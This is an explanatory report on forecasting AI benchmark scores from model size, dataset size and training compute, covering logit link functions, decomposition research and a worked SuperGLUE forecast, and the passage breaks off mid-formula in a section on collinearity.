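# Forecasting AI benchmark scores from model size, dataset size and other inputs

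## What it means to split a benchmark forecast into inputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems, and a benchmark score is the percentage of those tasks that a system gets right. The tasks and marking stay the same, so researchers can compare one system with another. Researchers and governments follow AI progress largely through these scores, so it is useful to know roughly what they will be in one to three years.

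The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot past scores against the date and extend the line. This method, direct extrapolation, has worked at least once. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in their research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards. The extended line had a program overtaking the best human player in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Russell and Norvig had three decades of ratings, and most AI benchmarks are at most a few years old.

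A forecaster can instead use decomposition, which means estimating how large the inputs to AI systems will be on the date in question, separately estimating what score inputs of that size produce, and combining the two estimates. Someone forecasting a wheat harvest might similarly estimate the planted area and the yield per hectare. An input indicator is any measurable quantity with a trend over time that can be used for the first estimate, as planted area is for wheat. For AI, the usual candidates are model size, training dataset size and the amount of computation used in training.

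### The basic terms

Most of this work concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Model size (N) is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares them to knobs. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which would fill about 700 gigabytes on a disk.

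Dataset size (D) is the amount of training text. Researchers now count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens), but older work often used gigabytes. For scale, English Wikipedia had about 4.6 billion words in September 2024, and Our World in Data estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was trained on more than 2,000 times as much text.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For a standard language model, it is about 6 × N × D, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D), so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure that *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) lists. A high-end gaming graphics card running at full speed for a year performs about 1.1 × 10²¹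 FLOP, so it would need nearly 290 years to train GPT-3.

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token over a large body of text, and lower is better. Suppose the text so far is "put the kettle on and I'll make the" and the next token is "tea". The error on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "tea", so it is 0.69 if the model gave it 50% and 3.0 if it gave it 5%. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, dataset size or compute.

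The last two terms, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, describe ways to prepare a trained model for a test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, defines both. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model reads before it answers. If the task is translation, the text gives some English words with their French equivalents, then the word to translate.

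A forecaster has to specify whether a benchmark score is few-shot or fine-tuned, because one model can get quite different scores with each method. Brown and colleagues noted that, until their paper, few-shot results had been much worse than the best fine-tuned ones.

### The 2020 proposal

Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that forecasters widely use decomposition when uncertainty is high, and said it would help to demonstrate the steps for AI. Their example was SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark launched in May 2019, whose headline score is an average over eight tasks. In the paper that introduced it, *SuperGLUE* (2019), systems built on Google's BERT model trailed humans by nearly 20 points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists a top score of 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8.

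Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested forecasting the SuperGLUE score on a set date, such as 1 January 2021, from two inputs: the size of the largest trained model, in parameters, and the size of the largest cleaned dataset, in gigabytes. ("Cleaned" presumably means filtered to remove duplicates and junk.) In a proposal only a couple of sentences long, they called the experiment relatively simple, likened it to that year's scaling-law research "but for forecasting", and left it for others to carry out.

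Splitting a forecast into inputs is a little complicated because the largest model, the largest dataset and the top score on a given date may all belong to different systems. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, excluding "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. But Brown and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning, at a time when fine-tuned models held most of the records.

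The agenda came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, organisers collate the answers, and the experts then rate the collated list. Of 32 experts invited, 15 answered the opening questionnaire and 12 went on to score the results from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They could skip items, so the number of raters varies by item.

| What the experts rated | Importance | Feasibility | Raters |
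|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, as a method | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| *Average over all methods* | 3.64 | 3.88 | |
| Which indicators are most useful? | 4.10 | 3.89 | 8 |
| How can we decompose AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast? | 4.11 | 3.64 | 11 |
| How can we model AI progress? | 3.76 | 3.21 | 9 |
| *Average over all questions* | 3.83 | 3.35 | |

So the experts rated indicators, extrapolation and decomposition somewhat higher than building a model out of them. This is weak evidence, because six or eight people is very few, and most of the 15 belonged to the community around the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, according to the post there that announced *Forecasting AI Progress*. The panel also never rated the SuperGLUE experiment, which was the authors' own idea. The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important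 question, at 4.62. One way is a back-test, which fits the method to data up to some past date, uses it to forecast what came next, and compares the forecast with what happened.

### From a date to a score

A full decomposed forecast has three steps. First, the forecaster uses a trend to predict the inputs, such as model size and dataset size, on a given date. Second, a formula converts the inputs into an intermediate quantity, either a loss or a capability score, which is a single number for a model's general ability. Third, a fitted curve called the link function converts that quantity into a benchmark score.

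A middle quantity is useful because of a mismatch that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already pointed out. Loss improves smoothly as compute grows, so it is easy to extrapolate, but in 2020 nobody had a good understanding of what a given loss implied for performance on future tasks. Task scores are closer to what people care about, but they often move in jumps. The chain is meant to confine extrapolation to the smooth trend and leave the difficult conversion to task scores until the end.

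Studies differ mainly in what they put in the middle, and some put nothing there. Going from inputs straight to the score is the most literal reading of the 2020 proposal. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, test a version with a single input. They fit

score = σ(a·x + b)

where x is the logarithm of training compute, a and b are fitted numbers, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve explained below. With the proposal's two inputs, the bracket would hold a·ln N + b·ln D + c.

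Forecasts that go through loss use a scaling law to predict the loss. For example, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) computes each model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training data, then fits a sigmoid from loss to the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) also uses a sigmoid, but fits its floor and ceiling too. The floor accounts for the multiple-choice questions that a model with a very high loss still gets right by guessing.

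A capability score in the middle requires results from many models, but no knowledge of how anyone built them. Pimpale and colleagues try two such scores. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better. The other is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, roughly the weighted average that best separates strong models from weak ones. They fit a straight line from the input to the capability score using only record-setting models, and then a sigmoid from the capability score to the benchmark using all models, on the assumption that this last relationship is the same for record-setters and for the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale as the models' capability:

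score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Pimpale and colleagues argue for the middle step on practical grounds, because there may be more data for each half of the chain than for the whole. A new benchmark may have results for only a dozen models, but forecasters can estimate the trend in general capability from every model with a rating. However, each extra link can introduce error, and an error in an early link carries into all the later ones.

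### The sigmoid and the logit

All these routes end in a sigmoid curve because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A straight line fitted to past scores will eventually forecast an impossible score, such as 110%. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a number between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where it passes through 50%.

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. For a score p, expressed as a fraction, it is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A sigmoid becomes a straight line on the logit scale, so a forecaster can convert past scores to logits, fit a line, extend it, and convert the result back to a score.

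| Logit | Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Gain from one logit lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 7 points |

As the last column shows, equal steps in logits produce different gains in percentage points. A benchmark score may rise 23 points after one round of growth in the inputs and only 7 after a later round of the same size. Progress would then appear to slow in the raw scores, even though the straight line on the logit scale had continued.

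When guessing alone earns points, the curve needs to start at the guessing rate. On a four-option exam, that rate is 25%, so the halfway point is 62.5%.

### What the split is for

One use of splitting a forecast into inputs is to predict scores on a benchmark with little history. In 2020, SuperGLUE was only about a year old and had too few past scores to analyze the way Russell and Norvig analyzed chess, but model sizes and datasets had much longer records.

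The other use is to work out how the forecast would change if, for example, the input grew more slowly. Suppose the benchmark score is now 50%, each tenfold increase in training compute adds one logit, and compute grows tenfold every two years. The forecast is then 73% in two years and 88% in four. If tenfold growth takes four years instead, the forecasts drop to 62% and 73%. Direct extrapolation cannot produce the second pair of forecasts because it doesn't include compute.

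*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) splits a forecast into inputs using real data, though it forecasts time horizon rather than a benchmark score. Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Given OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending and an assumed trend after 2030, the model forecasts that agents able to handle month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

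An answer like that depends on compute causing the growth. A time series is weak evidence of this, since nearly everything about AI grew between 2019 and 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods stay the same and mostly the compute varies. The relationship held fairly well, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not call the evidence decisive. They also assume that better methods come from more computation for experiments, which rules out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research without extra hardware.

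That assumption is included because benchmark scores depend on more than model size and dataset size. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less training compute, raises scores in ways that N and D don't capture. So do post-training, which is the further training that follows the main run on text, and elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and extra computation that testers use to get the best score out of a finished model. A forecaster who starts from N and D has to add these effects separately.

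Missing data is another obstacle. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3's parameter count in their abstract, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders now know little about how developers build most advanced models. Because most leading models had no published compute figures, Pimpale and colleagues based their main forecasts on release date, which they treated as a proxy for growth in compute and better methods together. This avoids the missing data, but it also removes compute as a separate input, so the forecasts can't show what would happen if growth in compute slowed.

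## When splitting a forecast makes it more accurate

Gruetzemacher and colleagues backed their proposal to split the SuperGLUE forecast with one reference, a 2001 handbook chapter by the decision researcher Donald MacGregor. Much of the research on splitting has little to do with technology or the future. In a typical experiment, some people guess a figure from an almanac directly, others work it out part by part, and the researchers compare their errors.

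### Guessing in one go and guessing in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students up to five such questions each. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970 (the answer is 51 million). About half the students guessed the number directly. The others estimated the US population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used, and the percentage of packs that were colour film. Multiplying and dividing these gives an answer. Across three groups of students, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 5 to 21, and the median split estimate by a factor of 2 to 7. In 13 comparisons of this kind, splitting did worse once and significantly better nine times. It tended to help most on the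 hardest questions.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting mainly helps people avoid estimating numbers too large to have any feel for. For example, the 1975 paper, as first printed, gave the number of postcards in a Philadelphia radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

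To test the idea, they first reanalysed the 1975 results and those of a similar study from 1988. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. Nine problems had very large answers that people were very unsure of, and splitting helped on all nine. The typical error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0 on the six from 1988 and from 18.0 to 5.7 on the three from 1975. On six other problems, splitting made no overall difference. The typical ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3 on five of them, all from 1988, and the ratio fell from 5.4 to 2.3 on the sixth.

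However, MacGregor and Armstrong chose their cut-offs after seeing the data, and five of the 1988 study's 16 problems fell into neither group. Their own experiments are a better test. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper, randomly assigned them to answer direct or split questions on 10 problems, and collected 1,078 estimates.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split | Direct ÷ split |
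|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Land area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
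| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat, world, per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, though only three of those improvements (land area, accidents and wheat) were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other, as in the last column, gives a median improvement of about 4-fold, which is large. MacGregor and Armstrong report an improvement of roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead.

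MacGregor and Armstrong list three conditions for splitting to work: the target is hard to estimate, people can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The wheat problem met all three. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 15 million to 30 billion bushels, and splitting narrowed that range to between 4.5 billion and 35 billion. The immigrants problem didn't meet the second condition. Its parts included the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of nearly two, and people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the answer.

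In the paper, splitting eliminated some very large errors but didn't produce more close estimates, which matters for anyone who wants a forecast accurate to a few points. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of direct estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of split ones. People had expected 38.9% of direct estimates and 32.6% of split ones to be that close, so splitting made them slightly less overconfident.

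### Studies that found no gain

*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) asked people for probability distributions over quantities found in an almanac. Some people estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts that the experimenters chose, and some chose their own parts. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates, or on calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities matched how often the true values fell within the ranges they gave. However, direct estimates tended to be too low, while split estimates tended to be too high.

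MacGregor and Armstrong's data show the same shift. For athletic shoes, men's trousers and wheat, about three quarters or more of the split estimates were too high. If each part is a little too high, the errors compound when the parts are multiplied.

Henrion and colleagues' null result is hard to reconcile with the three conditions, because MacGregor and Armstrong report that the participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, and that the experimenters even gave them the US population. People can evidently feel surer about the parts without being more accurate overall. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (MacGregor, 2001), the chapter behind the SuperGLUE proposal, recommends splitting only when the forecaster can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the target. Accuracy is a sound criterion, but the null result suggests that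 confidence is a poor substitute for it.

The rest of his advice holds up better. He reserves splitting mostly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit. He suggests combining several estimates, and even several ways of splitting the same problem. He also warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) gives a more favourable summary of the field. It cites a review of 16 studies in which splitting improved accuracy every time, by an average of 35% in the eight studies that measured the size of the gain. Improvement in every study is hard to reconcile with the findings of Henrion and colleagues, or with the results for small quantities in the table above. J. Scott Armstrong also co-wrote the review and the 1975 and 1994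 papers, so the favourable evidence is less independent than it might seem from the number of studies.

### From almanac figures to benchmark scores

A benchmark score differs from the quantities on which splitting worked best. It lies between 0 and 100, so a forecast is unlikely to be off by a factor of 90. A forecaster who says 80% when the truth is 90% has an error ratio of 1.125, which is lower than either method achieved on any of the ten problems. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only for uncertain numbers of seven digits or more, so by their rule the forecaster should estimate the score directly.

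People are bad at estimating inputs like parameter counts and dataset sizes. Splitting a SuperGLUE forecast replaces a two-digit score with a dataset size and a parameter count in the billions, whereas the successful experiments replaced hard-to-estimate numbers with easier ones. This matters less for a forecaster who reads past model sizes from a table and fits a trend to them. MacGregor and Armstrong similarly note that in practical work, one would look up the US population.

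Forecasting a benchmark score also involves extending a trend, which almanac questions don't test. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared split forecasts with a control group. One who had, Edmundson (1990), got better results when people estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random part of a series separately. But that method splits the series itself and uses no outside inputs, such as model size.

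Tessier and Armstrong compared two models of US hotel and motel sales in the 1960s, a case closer to forecasting benchmark scores from inputs. The first model extended four inputs (corporate profits, miles of intercity travel, room rates and aircraft speed) in straight lines and put the results into a formula for sales. The second extended past sales directly. When both started from the same official estimate of current sales, the model with inputs had an average error of 15.4%, against 11.2% for the direct one.

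Tessier and Armstrong tested whether a better figure for current sales improves the forecast, and found that it did. They don't discuss this comparison. The comparison covers only one market and 28 overlapping forecasts. The model with inputs did better than the simple trend at six and seven years ahead, but there were only three forecasts at those ranges. Still, this is the same procedure as the 2020 proposal, and on average it was less accurate than the simple trend.

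Once the forecast date has passed, a benchmark forecaster can put the actual model and dataset sizes into the formula and see how much of the error remains. This helps show whether the inputs or the formula went wrong. *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, a chapter on two models of the US economy, similarly separates errors in a model's equations from errors in the forecaster's guesses about future inputs.

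### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster estimates a future model's training compute by multiplying model size by dataset size. Errors in these estimates are easiest to handle as base-10 logarithms, because multiplying the parts means adding their logarithms. An error of 0.3 on this scale is a factor of 2, and an error of 1 is a factor of 10.

If the two parts have typical errors s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the typical error of the product is

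s = √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ·s₁·s₂)

With an error of 0.3 in each part, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Combined error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| 0.39 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

If a direct estimate of compute would have an error of 0.5, splitting it into two parts with errors of 0.3 each helps when those errors are independent (combined error 0.42) and hurts when they are perfectly correlated (0.6). The break-even correlation is 0.39. With three independent parts, each with an error of 0.3, the combined error is 0.52, slightly worse than the direct estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong give a simpler example of errors in the same direction, in which two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

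Errors in forecasts of model size and dataset size could be positively or negatively correlated. If developers spend more than the forecaster expected, both the model and the dataset will probably be larger than forecast, and the errors will reinforce each other when the two forecasts are multiplied to estimate compute. But a developer with a fixed compute budget who builds a larger model has to train it on less text. The errors then partly cancel in the product, and a forecaster who only needs compute may do better to forecast it directly.

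The link function turns an error in compute into an error in the score. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit, overestimating compute by 0.42 orders of magnitude turns a true score of 50% into a forecast of 60%. Errors of 0.5 and 0.6 give 62% and 65%. For a true score of 95%, all three errors give a forecast of about 97%. So the choice of whether to split can greatly affect the accuracy of the compute estimate but barely affect the accuracy of the score forecast. These figures leave out errors in the link function. A full forecast has enough uncertain parts that simulation is usually easier than a formula.

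When errors in the parts are strongly correlated, Armstrong (2001), in *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, prefers splitting a forecast into parts that are added rather than multiplied. SuperGLUE's headline score could be split this way because it is an average of task scores. If a forecaster is 5 points too high on every task, the forecast for the average will also be only 5 points too high.

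### When the chain repeats the direct trend

For chains, in which one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, Armstrong also recommends building a model for each link and feeding the forecast from one into the next, provided that the relationships are well known and the forecaster can predict the timing accurately. A split benchmark forecast works this way. But under quite ordinary conditions, the chain gives the same forecast as a line through the past scores.

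Let t be the release date, x the logarithm of training compute, and y the benchmark score in logits. A forecaster fits one straight line from date to compute and another from compute to score:

x = a + b·t

y = c + d·x

Putting the first into the second gives

y = (c + d·a) + (d·b)·t

which is another straight line in the date. If compute grows tenfold every two years (b = 0.5) and each tenfold increase adds one logit (d = 1), the score rises by half a logit a year. Had the forecaster ignored compute and fitted scores to dates for the same models, the slope would also have been half a logit, as long as date affected scores only through compute. The detour through compute has then added nothing.

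Date does affect scores in other ways, since better training methods also raise them. Let g be the yearly gain in score among models with the same compute, and let r² be the share of the variation in compute that a straight line in the date accounts for. If the forecaster fits all the lines by ordinary least squares to the same models, then

direct slope − chain slope = g × (1 − r²)

For example, suppose better methods add 0.4 logits a year on top of the 0.5 from compute, so the direct trend is 0.9 logits a year. If r² is 0.5, because developers release small models as well as large ones every year, the chain includes only half of the effect of better methods and its slope is 0.7. If the average score on a benchmark was 50% at the midpoint of the data, the direct trend gives 94% three years later and the chain gives 89%. Back-tests that compare release date with compute as predictors can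 show how much this matters in practice.

### Where a gain can come from

A chain can be more accurate than the direct trend if it uses data that the direct trend can't. Suppose a benchmark is one year old and has scores for 12 models, released evenly over the year, and the scores scatter by about half a logit around any fitted line. With only one year of data, the estimated yearly slope has a standard error of about half a logit, which adds an error of about one logit to a forecast two years out.

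But if those 12 models span a factor of 1,000 in training compute, and the large ones did not all come out last, the same scores give a much better estimate of the effect of compute, with a standard error of about 0.17 logits per tenfold increase. If compute grows tenfold in two years, this adds an error of 0.17 logits to the two-year forecast. For a central forecast of 73%, one standard error either way gives a range of 50% to 88% for the direct trend and 70% to 76% for the chain. Allowing for an error of 0.3 in the logarithm of future compute widens the chain's range to between 66% and 79%, which is still much narrower than the direct trend's. However, the chain's range assumes that methods don't improve, and one year of scores is too little to measure how fast they do.

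When scores are near 100%, a chain that ends in a sigmoid will also be more accurate than a straight line through raw scores. That improvement comes from the sigmoid rather than from splitting the forecast, and a forecaster can fit a sigmoid to scores and dates without using any inputs.

The forecaster may also know something about the future of an input, for example that growth in compute will slow. A chain uses this information correctly only if its fitted effect of compute matches the real one. If compute instead followed the date perfectly in the example with better methods, so that r² was 1, the chain would match the direct trend of 0.9 logits a year. But it would do so by attributing the whole trend to compute, with a fitted effect of 1.8 logits per tenfold increase when the real effect is 1. If growth in compute then halved and methods kept improving as before, scores would rise by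 0.65 logits a year, while the chain would forecast 0.45. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the forecaster needs comparisons within a single model family, like those Whitfill and colleagues made.

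## A two-input forecast worked through: SuperGLUE on 1 January 2021

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left their SuperGLUE experiment for others to run. The reconstruction below uses only figures that a forecaster could have found by August 2020, but it was made for this report in 2026, when the outcome was known, so it isn't a fair test of foresight.

The target is the highest average score on the public SuperGLUE leaderboard on 1 January 2021. The average gives the eight tasks equal weight. The rules in *SuperGLUE* allow almost any system to enter, including an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models.

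### The models a forecaster could have used

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model used as SuperGLUE's first baseline. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes BERT retrained on ten times as much text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes T5, a Google model trained in five sizes on the same text.

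| Model | Parameters | Text, GB | SuperGLUE score | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | about 340 million | 16 | 69.0 | Fine-tuned |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 160 | 84.6 | Fine-tuned |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 750 | 63.3 | Fine-tuned |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 750 | 76.2 | Fine-tuned |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 750 | 82.3 | Fine-tuned |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 750 | 86.4 | Fine-tuned |
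| T5-11B | 11 billion | 750 | 88.9 | Fine-tuned |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570, plus books and other text | about 72 | Few-shot |

Raffel and colleagues report 88.9 for T5-11B, but the task scores beside it average 89.25, and the leaderboard later showed 89.3. The fits below use 88.9.

The 570 GB that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives as the size of GPT-3's whole training text covers only the filtered web pages. The other sources, which Brown and colleagues list in tokens, make up about a fifth of all the tokens. If they take up as much space per token as the web pages, the full dataset is about 690 GB.

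GPT-3 was the largest model, but T5 had the largest cleaned dataset, C4. Raffel and colleagues built C4 from one month of web pages. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, removed repeated passages, and dropped any page containing a curly bracket, since curly brackets usually meant computer code.

The forecast date was about four months away, so the simplest assumption is that neither record would change. The inputs are then 175 billion parameters and 750 GB of data.

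### Extending the T5 line

The five T5 models share their text and most of their training method, so they give the cleanest estimate of the effect of size. Converting their scores to logits and fitting a straight line by least squares gives

logit(score) = −4.489 + 0.6657 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about two thirds of a logit.

| Parameters | Score | Logit | Gain per tenfold increase since the previous size | Score on the fitted line |
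|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 0.55 | | 66.6 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 74.4 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 80.6 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 1.85 | 0.56 | 85.8 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 2.08 | 0.39 | 90.0 |

For GPT-3's size, log₁₀(175 billion) is 11.243. The line gives 0.6657 × 11.243 − 4.489 = 2.995 logits, which is a score of 95.2%.

That forecast is probably too high, because the gain per tenfold increase in parameters shrinks at every step. The line is too high for the smallest and largest models and too low for the three in between. Going from 11 billion parameters to 175 billion is 1.20 tenfold increases. If the gain stays at its latest value, 0.39 logits per tenfold increase, the forecast is 2.08 + 1.20 × 0.39 = 2.55 logits, or 92.8%. Using a score of 89.3 for T5-11B would raise the two forecasts to 95.4% and 93.5%.

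With only five data points, the forecast is also very uncertain. Dropping T5-Small, the model least like GPT-3, lowers the straight-line forecast to 94.1%. The standard 95% range for a new model of GPT-3's size runs from 90.3% to 97.7%, and even that assumes the relationship is a straight line.

### How much room the benchmark had left

Fitting a sigmoid that rises to 100% means assuming that a good enough model could answer every question correctly. Human scores on two SuperGLUE tasks gave reason to doubt this in 2020. On MultiRC, a reading task with several candidate answers per question, humans judged every candidate correctly on only 51.9% of questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they scored 80.0%.

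Averaging the higher of the human and T5-11B scores on each task gives a rough ceiling of 91.45%, well below the straight-line forecast. To reach 95.2%, a model would need to average about 81% on MultiRC and WiC even if it scored perfectly on the other six tasks. T5-11B averaged 76% on those two tasks, and humans averaged 73%.

Refitting the T5 scores with this ceiling gives a much straighter line. The gains per tenfold increase become 1.4, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 logits, and the forecast for 175 billion parameters falls to 90.8%. With a ceiling of 95%, the forecast is 93.0%.

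The choice of ceiling therefore changes the forecast by more than four points. A forecaster in 2020 could have made this check, but a good ceiling is easy to pick in hindsight. The human scores aren't a hard limit either, because T5-11B had already beaten them on three tasks.

### Adding dataset size

Dataset size is the same for all five T5 models, so we cannot estimate its effect from them. We can instead compare BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same number of parameters but was trained on ten times as much text. RoBERTa scored 15.6 points higher. After a tiny adjustment for the difference in parameters, the gain from ten times as much text is 0.89 logits, which would mean that adding text helps more than adding parameters.

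But the two models also differ in how much training they received and how their teams prepared them for the tests. Raffel and colleagues' comparisons with their own baseline imply that RoBERTa received 16 times as much training as BERT. On WSC, a task about working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored 64.3% and RoBERTa 89.0%, which alone accounts for about 3 points of the 15.6-point gap. *SuperGLUE* attributes BERT's poor WSC result to the small training set and a lack of extra examples.

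*SuperGLUE* also includes a version of BERT trained on related tasks before fine-tuning. It scored 71.5%, compared with 69.0% for BERT without that extra training, although both had the same model size and original training text.

Other comparisons give very different estimates. The table below expresses each one as the effect of ten times more text. The last four rows come from experiments in which Raffel and colleagues changed the text but kept the amount of training and the model (about 220 million parameters) the same.

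| Comparison | Amount of text | Effect of ten times more text, logits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large to RoBERTa-large | 16 to 160 GB | +0.89 |
| RoBERTa-large to a T5 of the same size (interpolated) | 160 to 750 GB | −0.59 |
| Wikipedia and books to C4 | 20 to 745 GB | −0.06 |
| C4 to the same web pages with little filtering | 745 GB to 6.1 TB | −0.17 |
| Small part of C4 to a larger part | 8 million to 134 million tokens | +0.39 |
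| Larger part of C4 to the full dataset | 537 million to 34 billion tokens | −0.02 |

T5's design partly explains the second row. T5 uses one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output, so it has about twice as many parameters as a BERT-style model that takes similar compute to run. T5-Large may therefore be a fairer match for RoBERTa-large, but it too scored lower (82.3% against 84.6%), even though its dataset had nearly five times as much text.

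In the third row, Wikipedia and books gave a score 1.9 points higher than C4, and the content of the text explains much of the difference. Almost all of the gain came from MultiRC, which draws heavily on fiction. In the fourth row, eight times as much text as C4, with little filtering, gave a score 3.3 points lower, which shows why the proposal specified a *cleaned* dataset.

In the last two rows, the amount of text mattered when it was repeated hundreds or thousands of times during training. When there was enough text to limit this to 64 repetitions, adding more made no difference. The effect of dataset size therefore depends on the length of the training run, which one fixed coefficient can't account for.

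### Two inputs that move together

A regression can estimate both effects at once from the seven fine-tuned models. With D as the dataset size in gigabytes, the result is

logit(score) = −4.565 + 0.632 × log₁₀(N) + 0.152 × log₁₀(D)

For 175 billion parameters and 750 GB of text, the formula forecasts 95.2%. The T5 line gives the same figure, so adding dataset size has not changed the forecast. Doubling the dataset would raise it by only 0.2 points, and even that effect is unreliable because the coefficient for dataset size has a standard error of 0.21, larger than the coefficient itself. The formula also fits RoBERTa poorly, giving 76.4% instead of 84.6%.

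The regression estimates a sensible effect for size only because T5 came in five sizes. If a forecaster had followed the common practice of using only the best model from each project, the data would have been BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and T5-11B. With three coefficients, the regression would fit these three models perfectly, but the coefficients would be absurd.

BERT and RoBERTa are almost the same size, so in the formula the whole gap between their scores comes from the amount of training text, at 0.91 logits per tenfold increase. T5-11B has 4.7 times as much text as RoBERTa, which at that rate should add 0.61 logits, but its score is only 0.38 logits higher. The fitted effect of size is therefore negative, at −0.15 logits per tenfold increase. The forecast for 175 billion parameters is then 86.9%, lower than the score T5-11B already had.

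This problem, known as collinearity, arises whenever two inputs rise together. If r is the correlation between them, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²)

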